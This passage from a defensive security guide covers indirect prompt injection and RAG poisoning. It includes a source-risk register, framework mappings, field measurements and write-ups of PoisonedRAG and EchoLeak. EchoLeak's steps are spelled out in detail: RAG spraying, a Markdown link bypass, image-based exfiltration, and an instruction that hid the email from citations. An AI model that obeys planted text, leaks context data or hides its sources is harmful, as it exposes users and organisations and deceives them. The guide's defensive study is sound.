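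Successful tool results need the same scrutiny, even when they come from respectable suppliers, so the list of possible writers needs to include more than criminals. As part of its measures against abuse, Alibaba Cloud sent AI agents prompts that sought local data and operating instructions. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the company said in December that it would stop.

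Images can contain text too. If the assistant accepts a photograph of the machine's display, it may also read a note stuck to the machine, or lettering too faint for a person to notice.

Coding agents look for an instruction file in a project's folder and treat it as guidance from the developers. Many agents can also load *skills*, reusable folders of instructions, and sometimes scripts, for a particular kind of task. A filter that looks for instructions doesn't help much here because the agent is supposed to follow them, so the team has to ask who can change these files. Nakibly and Babo cite experiments in which poisoned rule files hijacked AI coding editors in up to 84% of attempts. Malicious instructions can also arrive in a software update. In July 2025, an update to Amazon's Q coding extension included a prompt that told the agent to delete files and cloud data, and Amazon took two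 days to release a patch.

Text from other models is the hardest to trace. Software projects increasingly leave hidden notes for their own agents in GitHub threads, recording who has claimed a task or what should happen next. Anyone who can comment can write an identical note. Nakibly and Babo found 47 notes across ten projects that recorded an approval or a bypassed check, which a forger could imitate to try to make unreviewed code look approved. Automatic summaries can also obscure who made a claim. When an application condenses a long conversation to save space, a stranger's claim from a forum can reappear as a plain statement in the assistant's own summary.

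### The fields of a register

A spreadsheet is enough for the register. Each row covers one source with one set of possible writers, so forum posts and help articles get separate rows even though they share an index. Persistent memory may need several rows because text can enter it through four write channels, which the section on memory explains.

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Source | The store or channel the text comes from |
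| Possible writers | Everyone who can alter the text, including through a synchronised copy, an email or a supplier's update |
| Path to the model | Each program that copies, converts or shortens the text on the way |
| Persistence | How long the text stays where a model can read it, and in whose sessions it can appear |
| Reachable data and actions | What the model can read, send or change once this text is in the window |
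| Provenance kept | How much of the text's history survives until the model reads it |
| Owner | A named person who can change or disconnect the source |
| Controls | What checks the text on the way in, and what limits the result |
| Last test | The date, the attacker's goal, the model version and the settings |

*Provenance* is a record of where a piece of content came from, who could alter it and how it reached the system. Many pipelines collect this record and then lose it. For example, an index may store the author of every forum post, but the search software passes on only the text.

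The path needs detail because small format conversions can change the risk. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) took 100 injections from real web pages and asked 13 models to summarise each page in four formats. The models followed 3.9% of the injections when they received plain text and 1.1% when they received the page's HTML. The conversion to plain text kept hidden words but removed the markup that showed they were hidden. The HTML figure is a little too low, since about a fifth of those runs ended in errors, mostly because the pages were too long for some models.

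Nakibly and Babo did the opposite with attacks from GitHub, removing the HTML comments along with the hidden words in them. None of the attacks then succeeded against any of the five models they tested. An inventory entry such as "converted to text" is therefore too vague. It should state whether the software removes hidden text or only the signs that it was hidden.

Teams can easily underestimate the data and actions that a source can reach. Unless the designers separate reading from acting, a seemingly harmless product manual can reach the same data and actions as every other source in the context window.

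A product may combine a hosted model with a search model that the company runs itself, and OWASP AI Exchange recommends recording who is responsible for each component. A company that rents its main model is still responsible for its own retrieved data and tool permissions. The guide also warns that test results depend on the model version and configuration, so the date of the last test is not enough to show whether its results still apply.

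### A rule for ranking the rows

A register of a real company's assistant can run to dozens of rows, and the team has to start somewhere. A simple rule gives each row a score from 1 to 3 for openness to outsiders ($O$), persistence ($P$) and reachable privilege ($R$), and multiplies them:

$$\text{priority} = O \times P \times R$$

| Score | Openness | Persistence | Reachable privilege |
|---|---|---|---|
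| 1 | Named employees | The text disappears when the conversation ends | The model's words go to a person, who decides what to do |
| 2 | Suppliers and contractors the company has approved | The text stays, but returns only for one customer | One customer's private data, or changes that staff can easily undo |
| 3 | Anyone, including anyone who can open a free account or send an email | The text stays and can reach many customers | Money, other people's data, or changes that nobody can undo |

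Openness counts only the people who can write to a source without breaking in, because an intruder could in principle write to any source. Persistence is worth recording because planted text tends to remain. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on web pages, some of which had archived copies from a year earlier. About two thirds of those copies already contained an injection.

The team uses the result, which runs from 1 to 27, to decide what to look at first. It doesn't measure the probability of an attack, and a row that scores 18 isn't twice as dangerous as one that scores 9. The three scores are only ranks, and multiplying them is a convenient way to move a row down the list when any of them is low. Teams should score each source as if it had no controls. Otherwise an untested filter would move its source to the bottom of the list.

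### The support assistant's register

The six sources below all enter the same context window, so they share one entry for reachable data and actions. The assistant can read the customer's notes and tickets, open and change repairs, and arrange a replacement machine. A replacement costs money, so each row gets 3 for reachable privilege.

| Source | Possible writers | Path to the model | Persistence | $O \times P \times R$ |
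|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum posts | Anyone who signs up | Nightly indexing job, then search | Until someone deletes the post and rebuilds the index; any customer | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 |
| Help articles | Staff and the translation agency's freelancers | Synchronised folder, indexing job, then search | Until someone replaces the article; any customer | 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 |
| Tool metadata | The ticketing supplier | Fetched from the supplier's server before the conversation | Until the supplier changes it; every customer | 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 |
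| Ticket comments | The supplier, support staff, customers, anyone who emails the ticket address | Tool result | As long as the ticket exists; one customer | 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 |
| Saved notes | The assistant, and through it anyone whose text it had read | Loaded at the start of a session | Until someone deletes the note; one customer | 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 |
| Attachments and pasted text | The customer, and whoever wrote what she adds | Text extraction, then the user's message | This conversation, unless a note preserves it | 3 × 1 × 3 = 9 |

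The trace changed the order of the rows, because the help articles row would have scored 9 if only employees could edit the articles, as the diagram suggested. Four rows tie at 18, and the remaining fields help to choose among them.

| Source | Provenance kept | Owner | Controls | Last test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum posts | The index stores the author, but the search software drops it | Community manager | Spam moderation | Never |
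| Help articles | File name and date, but not the last editor | Head of documentation | Staff check the originals, but not the translations | Never |
| Tool metadata | Supplier and version | Lead developer | One review, at approval | At approval, with an older model |
| Ticket comments | Sender's address, which a sender can fake | Head of support | None | Never |
| Saved notes | Date only | Lead developer | Customers can ask staff to delete notes | With an older model |
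| Attachments and pasted text | File name and customer | Lead developer | Limits on type and size | This month, with the current model |

Among the tied rows, the ticket comments should come first, because they have no controls and strangers can write to them. The company has recently tested only the attachments, which have the lowest score. That fits the pattern Schneider described, in which teams check what users send and trust the rest. The tool metadata was reviewed, but the supplier can change a description after approval, a problem covered in the section on tool descriptions.

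A row's score can rise sharply even if nobody changes the source. Suppose a second model, with no tools, writes a weekly digest of the forum for support staff. Anyone can influence the digest, but no model reads it again and a person decides what to do with it, so it scores 3 × 1 × 1 = 3. Then an employee saves the digests in the folder of help articles. They now reach every customer's assistant as company documents, and the score rises to 27. The team has to update the register whenever someone connects a store to something new.

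### How the published lists classify these surfaces

Security teams usually have to report their findings under categories set by another organization, and OWASP publishes two relevant lists. The Top 10 for LLM Applications, whose current edition came out in August (OWASP, 2026), covers models as components of an application. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first published in December 2025, covers models that take actions, with tools and memory that lasts between sessions. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security company's guide to the new LLM edition, reports that OWASP considers neither list complete without the other. The support assistant has tools and memory, so both apply.

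The table gives the closest headings for some common surfaces. The agentic names come from FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a page in an AI governance framework.

| What an attacker plants | LLM list, 2026 | Agentic list |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction in a retrieved passage | LLM01 Prompt Injection | ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack |
| A false fact in a retrieved passage | LLM09 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, or LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | ASI06 Memory & Context Poisoning |
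| Text in saved memory | LLM01 or LLM09 | ASI06 |
| Text in tool metadata | LLM01 or LLM04 Supply Chain | ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities |
| A forged message from another agent | LLM01, with no separate entry | ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication |

The headings overlap most over memory. Invicti says that the 2026 edition widened Prompt Injection to include injections that persist in memory. According to SC Media, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses covers retrieval and the technology behind AI memory. The agentic list gives memory its own entry. Different teams could file the same poisoned note under any of these three headings, which would make their totals hard to compare.

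Tool schemas raise a more serious problem, because a team that relies only on the LLM list's entry for them would not check whether an outsider could write them. The list mentions tool schemas under LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure, which covers the risk that outsiders might read them. SC Media reports the sensible advice to assume that outsiders can read the schemas and to keep passwords out of them.

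MITRE ATLAS, from the American non-profit MITRE, catalogues what attackers do. Bahmad classifies instructions injected into retrieved content as ATLAS technique AML.T0051.001, indirect prompt injection. The same number applies to an instruction in a forum post, a ticket comment or a calendar invitation, so the team can't tell from it which source to fix.

ETSI, a European standards body, set out baseline security requirements for AI systems in TS 104 223, a 2025 specification. It gives duties to developers, operators and those who look after the data at each stage of a system's life, and doesn't classify attacks by the input they use. The register would help to meet one of these duties, which is to keep an inventory of assets and the connections between them. An appendix to OWASP's 2026 list matches its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS but not ETSI's. A company that has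 to satisfy both OWASP's list and ETSI's specification will need to match them itself.

The published headings work best as an extra column for reporting. Using them to search for surfaces would be risky, because several sources share a heading and some headings describe a different danger.

### What an AI bill of materials records and omits

Some companies already keep a bill of materials, which resembles an inventory of what the system reads. A *software bill of materials* lists the packages in a program, with their versions and suppliers. An AI bill of materials adds the models and datasets, typically with their licences, file fingerprints and known training sources. The two main formats for software bills of materials, CycloneDX and SPDX, both have fields for AI components.

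Such a list is very useful when a component turns out to be malicious. In March 2026, attackers placed a backdoor in LiteLLM, a package that many agent frameworks use to connect to language models. People downloaded the bad version nearly 47,000 times in the three hours it was available, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026). A company with an accurate list could quickly check whether any of its assistants contained that version.

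The same bill would be no help with a malicious forum post, because it describes what the company built or installed, and posts, tickets and saved notes arrive afterwards. It could list the help index as a dataset, but the entry would be out of date after the next night's indexing. It also doesn't usually record who can write to a source or what the model can do after reading it. A bill can name a tool server's supplier and version, but the tool descriptions arrive while the assistant is running and can change without a new version. The register should therefore use the same component names as the bill, so that staff can match entries between them.

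### What OWASP's incident records can tell a team

For the 2026 edition, OWASP checked its members' opinions against records of what had gone wrong for the first time. OWASP (2026) mentions thousands of real incidents. Steve Wilson, the project's co-chair, told the security company ReversingLabs that the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and that its classifiers found 6,639 with enough detail to sort. In the final ranking, the members' vote counted for three quarters and the incidents for one quarter.

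Prompt injection came first in the vote, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it wouldn't have reached the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP says teams fight it hard, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. Invicti goes further and takes the low count to mean the defences are working.

That may be right, but the records can't confirm it, because the count would also be low if few attackers had tried or if victims hadn't noticed. It may also be low because vulnerability databases mainly record product flaws that somebody found and reported. If one company's assistant follows instructions in a forum post and gives away an espresso machine, there is no faulty product version to report, and the company may prefer to keep quiet. Some injections may also be recorded under another category. For example, a case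 that ended in a leak could be listed under Sensitive Information Disclosure.

Misinformation showed the opposite pattern, ranking near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record. The category includes errors the model made up on its own, so its ranking doesn't show how often someone planted the false information.

The records also don't give a rate, since nobody knows how many assistants were running or how many requests they handled. A team therefore can't use them to enter a probability in the register. The headline of the Help Net Security article about LiteLLM needs similar caution because it attributes most agentic security failures to prompt injection, while the figure offered is that OWASP links the technique to six of the ten agentic categories. That figure describes how much the categories overlap and doesn't count failures.

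### Injections found in the wild

Searches of real content give a better idea of how often people attempt these attacks, because the researchers know how much they searched. Nakibly and Babo examined 142.7 million GitHub issues, code proposals and comments dating from August 2025 to September 2026. They found 2,281 cases of hidden text aimed at AI agents, but only 43 were attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items. Two thirds of the cases were projects' notes to their own agents, and most of the rest either restricted what agents could do or configured a team's AI reviewer. The overall rate of hidden text more than doubled in four months, but projects' notes to their own agents grew fivefold in that time, so the increase is weak evidence that attacks became more common.

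More than half of the 43 attacks, though, targeted the project's own agents for sorting issues, reviewing code or running automated checks. One in five named the agent's real tools or output fields, so the attacker had apparently studied the project's set-up. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. Both researchers work at Radware, which sells security products and could gain from overstating the threat, but they found only 43 attacks in 142.7 million items.

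Most injections on the open web aren't designed to steal data. Khodayari and colleagues found thousands that instructed models to produce random numbers or other nonsense, and thousands more meant to protect personal information or copyright. Only 13 were meant to extract data and 157 to run commands. Those few matter more to the espresso company than their number suggests, because they were aimed mainly at customer-support agents. Only 1.4% of the injections came from users' comments and posts, which is how an attack would reach the company's forum, but the crawl probably missed a lot of this content because much of it is behind a login.

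Google also searched a public archive of the web and found mostly pranks, experiments and attempts to promote businesses, with little sign of the more advanced data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no absolute number, so the increase could be from a very small base. The security company Forcepoint found more purposeful examples, including a page with complete instructions for a PayPal payment. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026).

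*Fooling AI Agents*, from the security vendor Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research team, gives a more alarming account, in which attackers are actively using the technique as a weapon. Its main example is a scam advertisement for "military" sunglasses, with hidden text that told an AI reviewer to approve it. The advertisement is good evidence of an attempt, but the team knew of no confirmed case in which such text had fooled an advertising checker in use.

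All these counts are uncertain, because it is hard to tell an attack from a discussion of one. Nakibly and Babo first searched a month of GitHub for typical phrases. Of the 123 candidates left after filtering, 116 were false alarms, many of them security reports that quoted an attack. A company that searches its own forum this way should expect many false alarms too. Unit 42's article begins with an instruction to AI agents not to follow the commands it quotes, and a simple scanner might well flag that instruction. Phrase searches also miss attacks that use unfamiliar wording or other languages, so the web totals are probably too low.

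In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined about 200,000 CVs that the recruitment company hireEZ had collected over several years. Roughly 1% contained hidden injections, a rate hundreds of times higher than on the open web, and it had risen noticeably in the past year or two. More than 90% of the injections contained no explicit instruction, and many detectors miss injections of this kind.

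Motive probably explains the difference. A job applicant has something to gain and good reason to think that a model will read his CV, while the author of an average web page has neither. The ranking rule leaves motive out because it is harder to observe than who has an account, but motive is still a sensible way to break a tie. For example, a customer who wants a free repair knows that the support assistant will read her ticket, and she can word it to influence the assistant.

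## Retrieved documents and how to guard the index

Forum posts ranked highest in the espresso company's register, and they reach the support assistant through the same index as the manuals and help articles. Software builds and searches that index in eight steps, and each step gives an attacker a different opportunity.

### The retrieval pipeline

During *collection*, a connector or web crawler copies documents from their sources. An attacker needs write access to one source, or control of an account that has it. *Text extraction* then turns each web page, PDF or email into plain text. This step can give the model words that no human reader saw, as the hidden line in the applicant's CV showed.

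*Splitting* cuts the text into passages, since a whole manual is too long to compare with a question. A cut can separate a statement from the words that limit it. If a help article quotes an old replacement policy under the heading "Withdrawn in 2024", the policy may enter the index without its heading. Splitting also favours long documents, because each passage has its own chance of matching a question.

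At the *embedding* step, an attacker who knows which embedding model the company uses can adjust the wording of a text until its embedding is close to that of a chosen question. The attacker could also tamper with the model itself. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe attacks that train a hidden association into the search model, so that a trigger brings up the attacker's text. A team that downloads its embedding model should therefore pin the version, as it would for any other package.

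*Indexing* saves each embedding with its passage in a *vector store*, a database built to find nearby embeddings. Someone who can write to the store directly can attach new text to a harmless passage's embedding, and a review of the original documents won't reveal the change.

An attacker can interfere with the *search* by adding text to the question, but he needs a way to get it there, such as a phrase that the user copies from elsewhere. Many systems then apply a *ranking* step, in which a slower model compares each candidate with the question or a formula favours recent and popular posts. A new post with a few votes from friends may rank highly under such a formula.

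Injected instructions and false facts take effect after they enter the context window. Some attacks only try to make the model refuse to answer customers' questions on a particular topic.

Xu and colleagues surveyed 64 attack papers and 56 defence papers. They count 42 attack papers that plant content before the search, but only 4 defence papers that mainly protect the index itself. Experts chose the papers from a much larger eligible set, so the counts partly reflect their choices. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that most published defences act after the poisoned passage is in the index.

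### The two conditions a poisoned passage must meet

Zou and colleagues break the attacker's task into two conditions. The *retrieval condition* is that the search returns the planted passage for the target question. The *generation condition* is that the passage changes the answer once the model has read it. The chance of success is therefore

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{answer changes} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

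A defence can reduce either factor, and halving both would cut the success rate to a quarter.

Even in a large collection, an attacker's passage can meet the retrieval condition by outranking only the few passages closest to the question. Suppose the espresso company's index holds 50,000 passages, the search returns the top five, and a customer asks whether error E4 entitles her to a replacement. The scores below are invented.

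| Place | No attack | One planted post | Five planted posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manual, 0.83 | Planted, 0.88 | Planted, 0.88 |
| 2 | Help article, 0.80 | Manual, 0.83 | Planted, 0.87 |
| 3 | Forum post, 0.76 | Help article, 0.80 | Planted, 0.85 |
| 4 | Forum post, 0.72 | Forum post, 0.76 | Planted, 0.84 |
| 5 | Help article, 0.69 | Forum post, 0.72 | Manual, 0.83 |

A single planted post reaches the top five if it scores above 0.69. If the attacker plants five posts, four take places and the fifth, at 0.81, just misses. The other 49,995 genuine passages don't affect the result. Adding several good articles on E4 replacements would raise the score an attacker has to beat, but adding a million passages about coffee recipes would not. This may explain why expanded collections made attacks less effective in a benchmark of 13 attacks and 7 defences that *SilentRetrieval* (2026) cites.

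### PoisonedRAG

In PoisonedRAG, Zou and colleagues used a separate piece of text to meet each condition. They had GPT-4 write a short false statement supporting the chosen answer, and checked that a model given only that statement would produce the answer. To get the statement retrieved, they put the target question in front of it so that the text would closely match the question. An attacker who knows the embedding model can optimise this opening.

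The attacker in their test couldn't read the collection or query the assistant's model, but he knew the wording of the question. He planted five passages for each of 100 factual questions, and the search returned five. An attack succeeded if the chosen wrong answer appeared in the model's reply. These results are for PaLM 2, a Google model of the time:

| Collection | Genuine passages | Success, embedding model unknown | Success, embedding model known |
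|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 97% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 99% | 94% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 91% | 90% |
| Wikipedia, with questions from Natural Questions | 21,015,324 | 95% | 97% |

Knowing the embedding model made little difference, and neither did a collection eight times as large.

Simpler attacks on Natural Questions show why both conditions matter. When the researchers planted only the question, the search returned every copy, but the text contained no answer, so just 3% of attacks succeeded. When they planted the false statement without the question, the search returned about half the copies, and 69% of attacks succeeded. An attack can therefore work even when poisoned text makes up only some of the search results.

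The attack still succeeded 87% of the time on Natural Questions when GPT-4 reworded the questions before the search, down from 97%. Removing exact duplicates had no effect because the planted passages all differed. A filter for unnatural text couldn't remove them without also discarding many genuine passages. Retrieving more passages did help, because the extra ones were genuine.

The models date from 2023, so the percentages are now mostly of historical interest. Success fell to between 52% and 72% against an agent that ran its own searches and reasoned between them. The tests used general-knowledge questions with short answers, which make success easy to measure but aren't typical of what a support assistant handles.

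### Later attacks and defences

Later attacks need fewer planted passages. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, which plants one passage per question and outperformed earlier attacks in the paper's tests on several datasets. *ToxicRAG* (2026) also allows one document per question. Its retrieval figures should be read carefully, because a search counts as a hit if it returns any planted document, even one written for a different question.

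In SilentRetrieval, the attacker uses the embedding model's parameters to find wording that scores highly in retrieval but still reads naturally. The attack carries over only partly to embedding models the attacker hasn't seen, so a company gets some protection by keeping its choice of model private, although PoisonedRAG did nearly as well without knowing the model's parameters.

Defences that look for oddities struggle with fluent text. *ProGRank* (Yin, Qi and Cheng, 2026) makes small random changes as it compares a passage with the question, and moves the passage down the ranking if the match proves unstable. It needs no training, and it improved robustness across several datasets and attacks. But if an ordinary person could have written a planted post, its match has no obvious reason to be unstable. Xu and colleagues identify the same weakness across the field, where defences often assume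 that poisoned text looks abnormal while attackers increasingly make it fit in.

*RevPRAG* (2024) looks for signs of poisoning in the model's internal activity as it answers. That requires access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a model usually don't have.

Most defences also assume that the attacker has picked particular questions in advance. About half the attacks in the survey (31 of 64) target a wider range of questions, such as any question about a certain product, but only 2 of the 56 defences address such attacks. The best-known attack on a commercial system was one of these wider attacks.

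### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mailboxes, files, internal sites and chat history. Only employees can use it, but anyone can add text to what it searches by emailing an employee. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could make Copilot send internal data to an outside server, and the victim only had to ask Copilot a question later.

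Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains how the attack passed each safeguard, including Microsoft's classifier for catching injected instructions before they reached the model. The researchers addressed their instructions to the email's human recipient and never mentioned an AI, and the classifier let the email through.

Copilot then had to retrieve the email for a question that the attacker couldn't predict. The researchers wrote a long email with many headings on common office topics, such as staff onboarding or leave, and repeated the instructions under each one. If the software split the email into passages, each would match a different set of questions. Ravia calls this *RAG spraying*. The researchers didn't know how Copilot's search worked, but in their tests it retrieved the email for questions on various topics.

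The retrieved text contained an instruction to pick out the most sensitive information in the model's context. Aim Security calls this an *LLM scope violation*, because text from outside the organisation causes the model to access data from inside it. Copilot was a confused deputy. It could read the data because the employee could, so every permission check worked correctly.

To get the data out, the instructions were to write a web address containing it. Copilot's output filter normally removed outside links, but it missed a less common way of writing them in Markdown, the notation Copilot uses for formatting. The researchers then replaced the link with an image, which a browser loads without a click. A browser policy allowed images only from approved addresses, but one approved Microsoft Teams service fetched any address it received, so it passed the request on to the attacker's server.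 The email also included a request that its reader not mention it, so Copilot's answer didn't name it as a source.

Aim Security reported the flaw privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and published it on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. It rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

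Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak* that Copilot now strips the less common links and embedded images from incoming external content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep external communications out of Copilot's answers in some contexts. Ravia writes that no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack, but Aim Security's *EchoLeak* page says that organisations can configure Copilot to ignore external emails. Microsoft's added options might explain this contradiction between the finders' accounts.

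These fixes closed particular routes, and similar ones have turned up before and since. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw, fixed in July 2024, in which a phishing email made the assistant collect data from the inbox and put it in a clickable link. In June 2026 Microsoft fixed another, SearchLeak, which began when the victim clicked a malicious link. OffSeq's *New attack turned Microsoft 365 Copilot into 1-click data theft tool* reports that SearchLeak also used an automatically loaded image and a trusted Microsoft service, this time Bing's image search. Limits on outgoing links (covered in a later section) would have contained all three attacks, because each carried the data out in a web address.

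A browser policy alone wouldn't be enough. ShadowLeak, a related attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, sent its request from the provider's servers, so the user's browser and the company's own monitoring might not have recorded it.

For retrieval, Reddy and Gujral mainly propose sorting sources into tiers of trust and drawing each answer from a single tier, using outside emails only when the employee asks for them. They didn't test this, but the reasoning is sound. If the outside email and the internal files never share a context window, instructions in the email can't direct the model to the files. The drawback is that the assistant can't compare a supplier's email with the contract when the two are in different tiers.

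### Controls on what enters the index

The simplest control is to index only sources on an approved list. This keeps a crawler from indexing an attacker's website, but it can't protect a source designed to accept content from outsiders. The espresso company's forum would be an approved source, as the employee's mailbox was for Copilot.

A stricter control is to hold new or edited documents in a queue until a person has seen exactly what changed and approved it. For the company's help articles, this would cover the translations that nobody currently checks. Reviewers are better at spotting an odd instruction than a wrong number in a language they half know. They also get tired, and a forum with hundreds of posts a day would overwhelm them.

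Reviewers should see the extracted text, because that is what the model will read. Better still, the software can extract only what a person would see, leaving out HTML comments, white text and characters too small to read. In Nakibly and Babo's GitHub tests, no attack succeeded once this was done. It wouldn't have stopped an EchoLeak email written in plain view, and it doesn't stop false claims, which work just as well when visible. It can also remove useful material, such as image descriptions for blind readers.

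Re-indexing can remove passages whose originals have changed or disappeared. If a moderator deletes a malicious post, the assistant can keep quoting it until the next indexing run. Some indexing jobs add new documents but never check for deleted ones, so the post stays in the index indefinitely. A full rebuild from the sources removes it, along with any text an intruder wrote directly into the vector store. But if a source still contains malicious text, the rebuild will index it again.

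### Permissions and separate indexes

An index can also give people documents they have no right to read. CrowdStrike, a security company, warns that content from internal wikis and shared sites often loses its access controls when it is indexed. A junior employee might then get the contents of an executive's document by asking the right question.

*Permission-aware retrieval* checks the user's rights each time she asks a question. If the index instead relied on a copy of each document's permissions made overnight, it would still admit someone who lost access this morning. The software should restrict the search to passages the user can read before it picks the top five. If it picks five first and then removes the ones she can't read, she may be left with one or none, even though a readable answer was in sixth place. It should also check the live permissions again before inserting the passages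 into the prompt.

Restrictions based on labels need their own tests because they can fail even when access permissions work. In January 2026 Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat began to summarise emails labelled confidential, despite policies that should have excluded them, as Underhill (2026) reports in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*. Microsoft told Windows Report that the bug affected users' own drafts and sent items, and that nobody saw information they weren't already authorised to see.

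Permission checks only control who can read a document, so a document that passes them can influence an answer no matter who wrote it. A forum post that everyone is allowed to read passes every check, as did the EchoLeak email.

Separate indexes address part of this problem. A firm that runs assistants for several client companies should give each client, or *tenant*, its own index, because one forgotten filter in a shared index could expose one client's documents to another. Indexes can also be separated by level of trust. If the espresso company keeps forum posts in one index and official documents in another, the application can search the official index first and the forum only when it finds nothing suitable. A planted post then can't push the manual out of the top five, but the application can still retrieve the post when the official documents don't cover the question.

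### Weaknesses of embeddings and vector stores

A vector store needs the same access rules, encryption and logs as the documents it was built from. Teams sometimes treat embeddings as meaningless numbers and protect them less carefully, but someone with a copy of them can reconstruct some of the original text, an attack called *embedding inversion*. A stolen vector store may reveal much of what the stolen documents would have. Embedding inversion is one of several risks covered in OWASP's entry on vector and embedding weaknesses, which Invicti says kept its scope in the 2026 list.

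An outsider may not need a copy of the index to learn what it contains. Xu and colleagues describe attacks that use ordinary questions to work out whether a particular document is in a private collection, or to extract its contents bit by bit. Even the presence of a patient's file in a hospital's collection could be sensitive. Permission checks limit these attacks to documents the questioner may already read, provided the checks run before the search.

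Embeddings are also an imperfect measure of meaning. Ravia's team altered the characters in a text, for example by replacing an s with a 5, and compared it with the original using one of OpenAI's embedding models. The similarity fell as low as 0.7, which was lower than the score for two unrelated phrases, one about greeting cards and the other about the philosophy of science. A filter that uses embeddings to find near-copies of a known malicious passage could therefore miss a lightly disguised copy that a capable language model would probably still understand.

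### Provenance and limits per source

Each passage should carry a provenance record that lists the document, its author or last editor, the date, the index it came from and a fingerprint of the original. The record should stay with the passage through to the answer. The company can then show customers where a claim came from, exclude posts from newly created accounts, and find everything a compromised account has written.

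The record shows who wrote a passage, but not whether the passage is true. The model also doesn't reliably give less weight to a passage marked "forum", for the same reasons that it doesn't reliably obey marks around untrusted text. So ordinary software has to act on the record before the passage is inserted.

A simple defence is to limit how many retrieved passages can come from a single source. If PoisonedRAG's five passages all came from one forum account, a limit of one per author would cut them to one. The limit should apply to authors as well as documents, or an attacker could split the text across five posts. A long email should count as one source, however many passages it is split into. An attacker can also open five accounts, so it is safer to treat the whole forum as one source. Even then, one planted passage can still get through, and CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG need only one per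 question.

### Agreement between independent sources

A planted passage does less harm if the answer has to rest on several passages. The usual method, which a system called RobustRAG introduced, is to have the model answer the question from each passage alone and then have software combine the answers. An instruction or false fact in one passage can then affect only one of those separate answers.

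In the simplest version, the most common answer wins. Suppose the attacker controls $m$ sources and the application accepts at most $c$ passages from each. If $g$ genuine passages lead to the right answer, the right answer is certain to win when

$$g > c \times m$$

If the company treats the whole forum as one source and accepts only one passage per source, it needs two genuine passages that answer the question to outvote a poisoned one. Without a limit, an attacker who fills four of the five places wins by four votes to one. Such guarantees always assume a maximum number of poisoned passages and no longer apply once the attacker exceeds it.

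The number of genuine passages retrieved also overstates $g$, because many won't address the question. The top five might contain two planted posts, the manual and two general articles about error codes. If only the manual mentions replacements, the planted answer has a two-to-one majority.

It is hard to establish that sources are independent. Three help articles that repeat one mistaken memo are one source, and so are a news story and the twenty websites that copied it. The method also requires a separate model call for each passage, and it does poorly on questions whose answer combines facts from two documents.

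*PRA-RAG* (2026) combines the evidence differently and calculates an upper limit on how far planted passages can shift its meaning. It is meant for false content rather than injected instructions. Its developers define the goal as

$$\min_{\mathcal{F}} \ \text{ASR} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{ACC} \ge \theta$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the method of combining passages, ASR is the attack success rate, ACC is the share of questions the system answers correctly, and $\theta$ is the lowest accuracy the user will accept. The condition on accuracy rules out a system that simply refuses every question. The calculated limit is reassuring, but it applies to a shift in meaning and not directly to the truth of the answer. A change from 30 days to 90 in a returns policy is a small shift in most measures of meaning and an expensive one for the company.

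### A false document from an authorised employee

In the hardest case, the attacker is an insider. Suppose a member of the documentation team also has a stake in a repair shop. He writes a help article which says that the company no longer services one of its older machines and recommends the shop. The article looks like all the others. It comes from an approved source, every word is visible, customers are allowed to read it, and its provenance is accurate.

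Older articles will state that the company services the machine whether or not the policy has changed, so comparing sources doesn't show whether the new article is false. A search that favours recent documents will pick the false article, but favouring agreement would make it keep returning old policies after every genuine change. The article would look the same if the same employee had made an honest mistake.

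The company has to decide who has authority over each kind of fact. It could let only the service department say which machines it repairs, and keep the list in a small database that the assistant queries directly. The employee's article might still appear in a search, but the application would take the answer from the database. For facts that exist only in prose, the company can require approval from both an editor and someone in the relevant department. An employee of the service department could still falsify the list, but this is ordinary fraud, which companies already guard against with second signatures and change records.

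### The cost in freshness and coverage

Most of these controls delay the information that reaches the assistant or reduce how much of it there is. If the espresso company issues a safety recall on a Friday afternoon, the reviewer approves the notice on Monday and the indexing job picks it up that night, then the assistant will tell customers until Tuesday that the machine is safe to use. A fast route for urgent notices would solve this, but an attacker would want to use it too, so it should require two people's approval.

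A rule that requires agreement has a similar effect on anything new, since the first report of a fault has no other report to confirm it. The company can't fully protect customers from false reports about last week's fault without also holding back some true ones.

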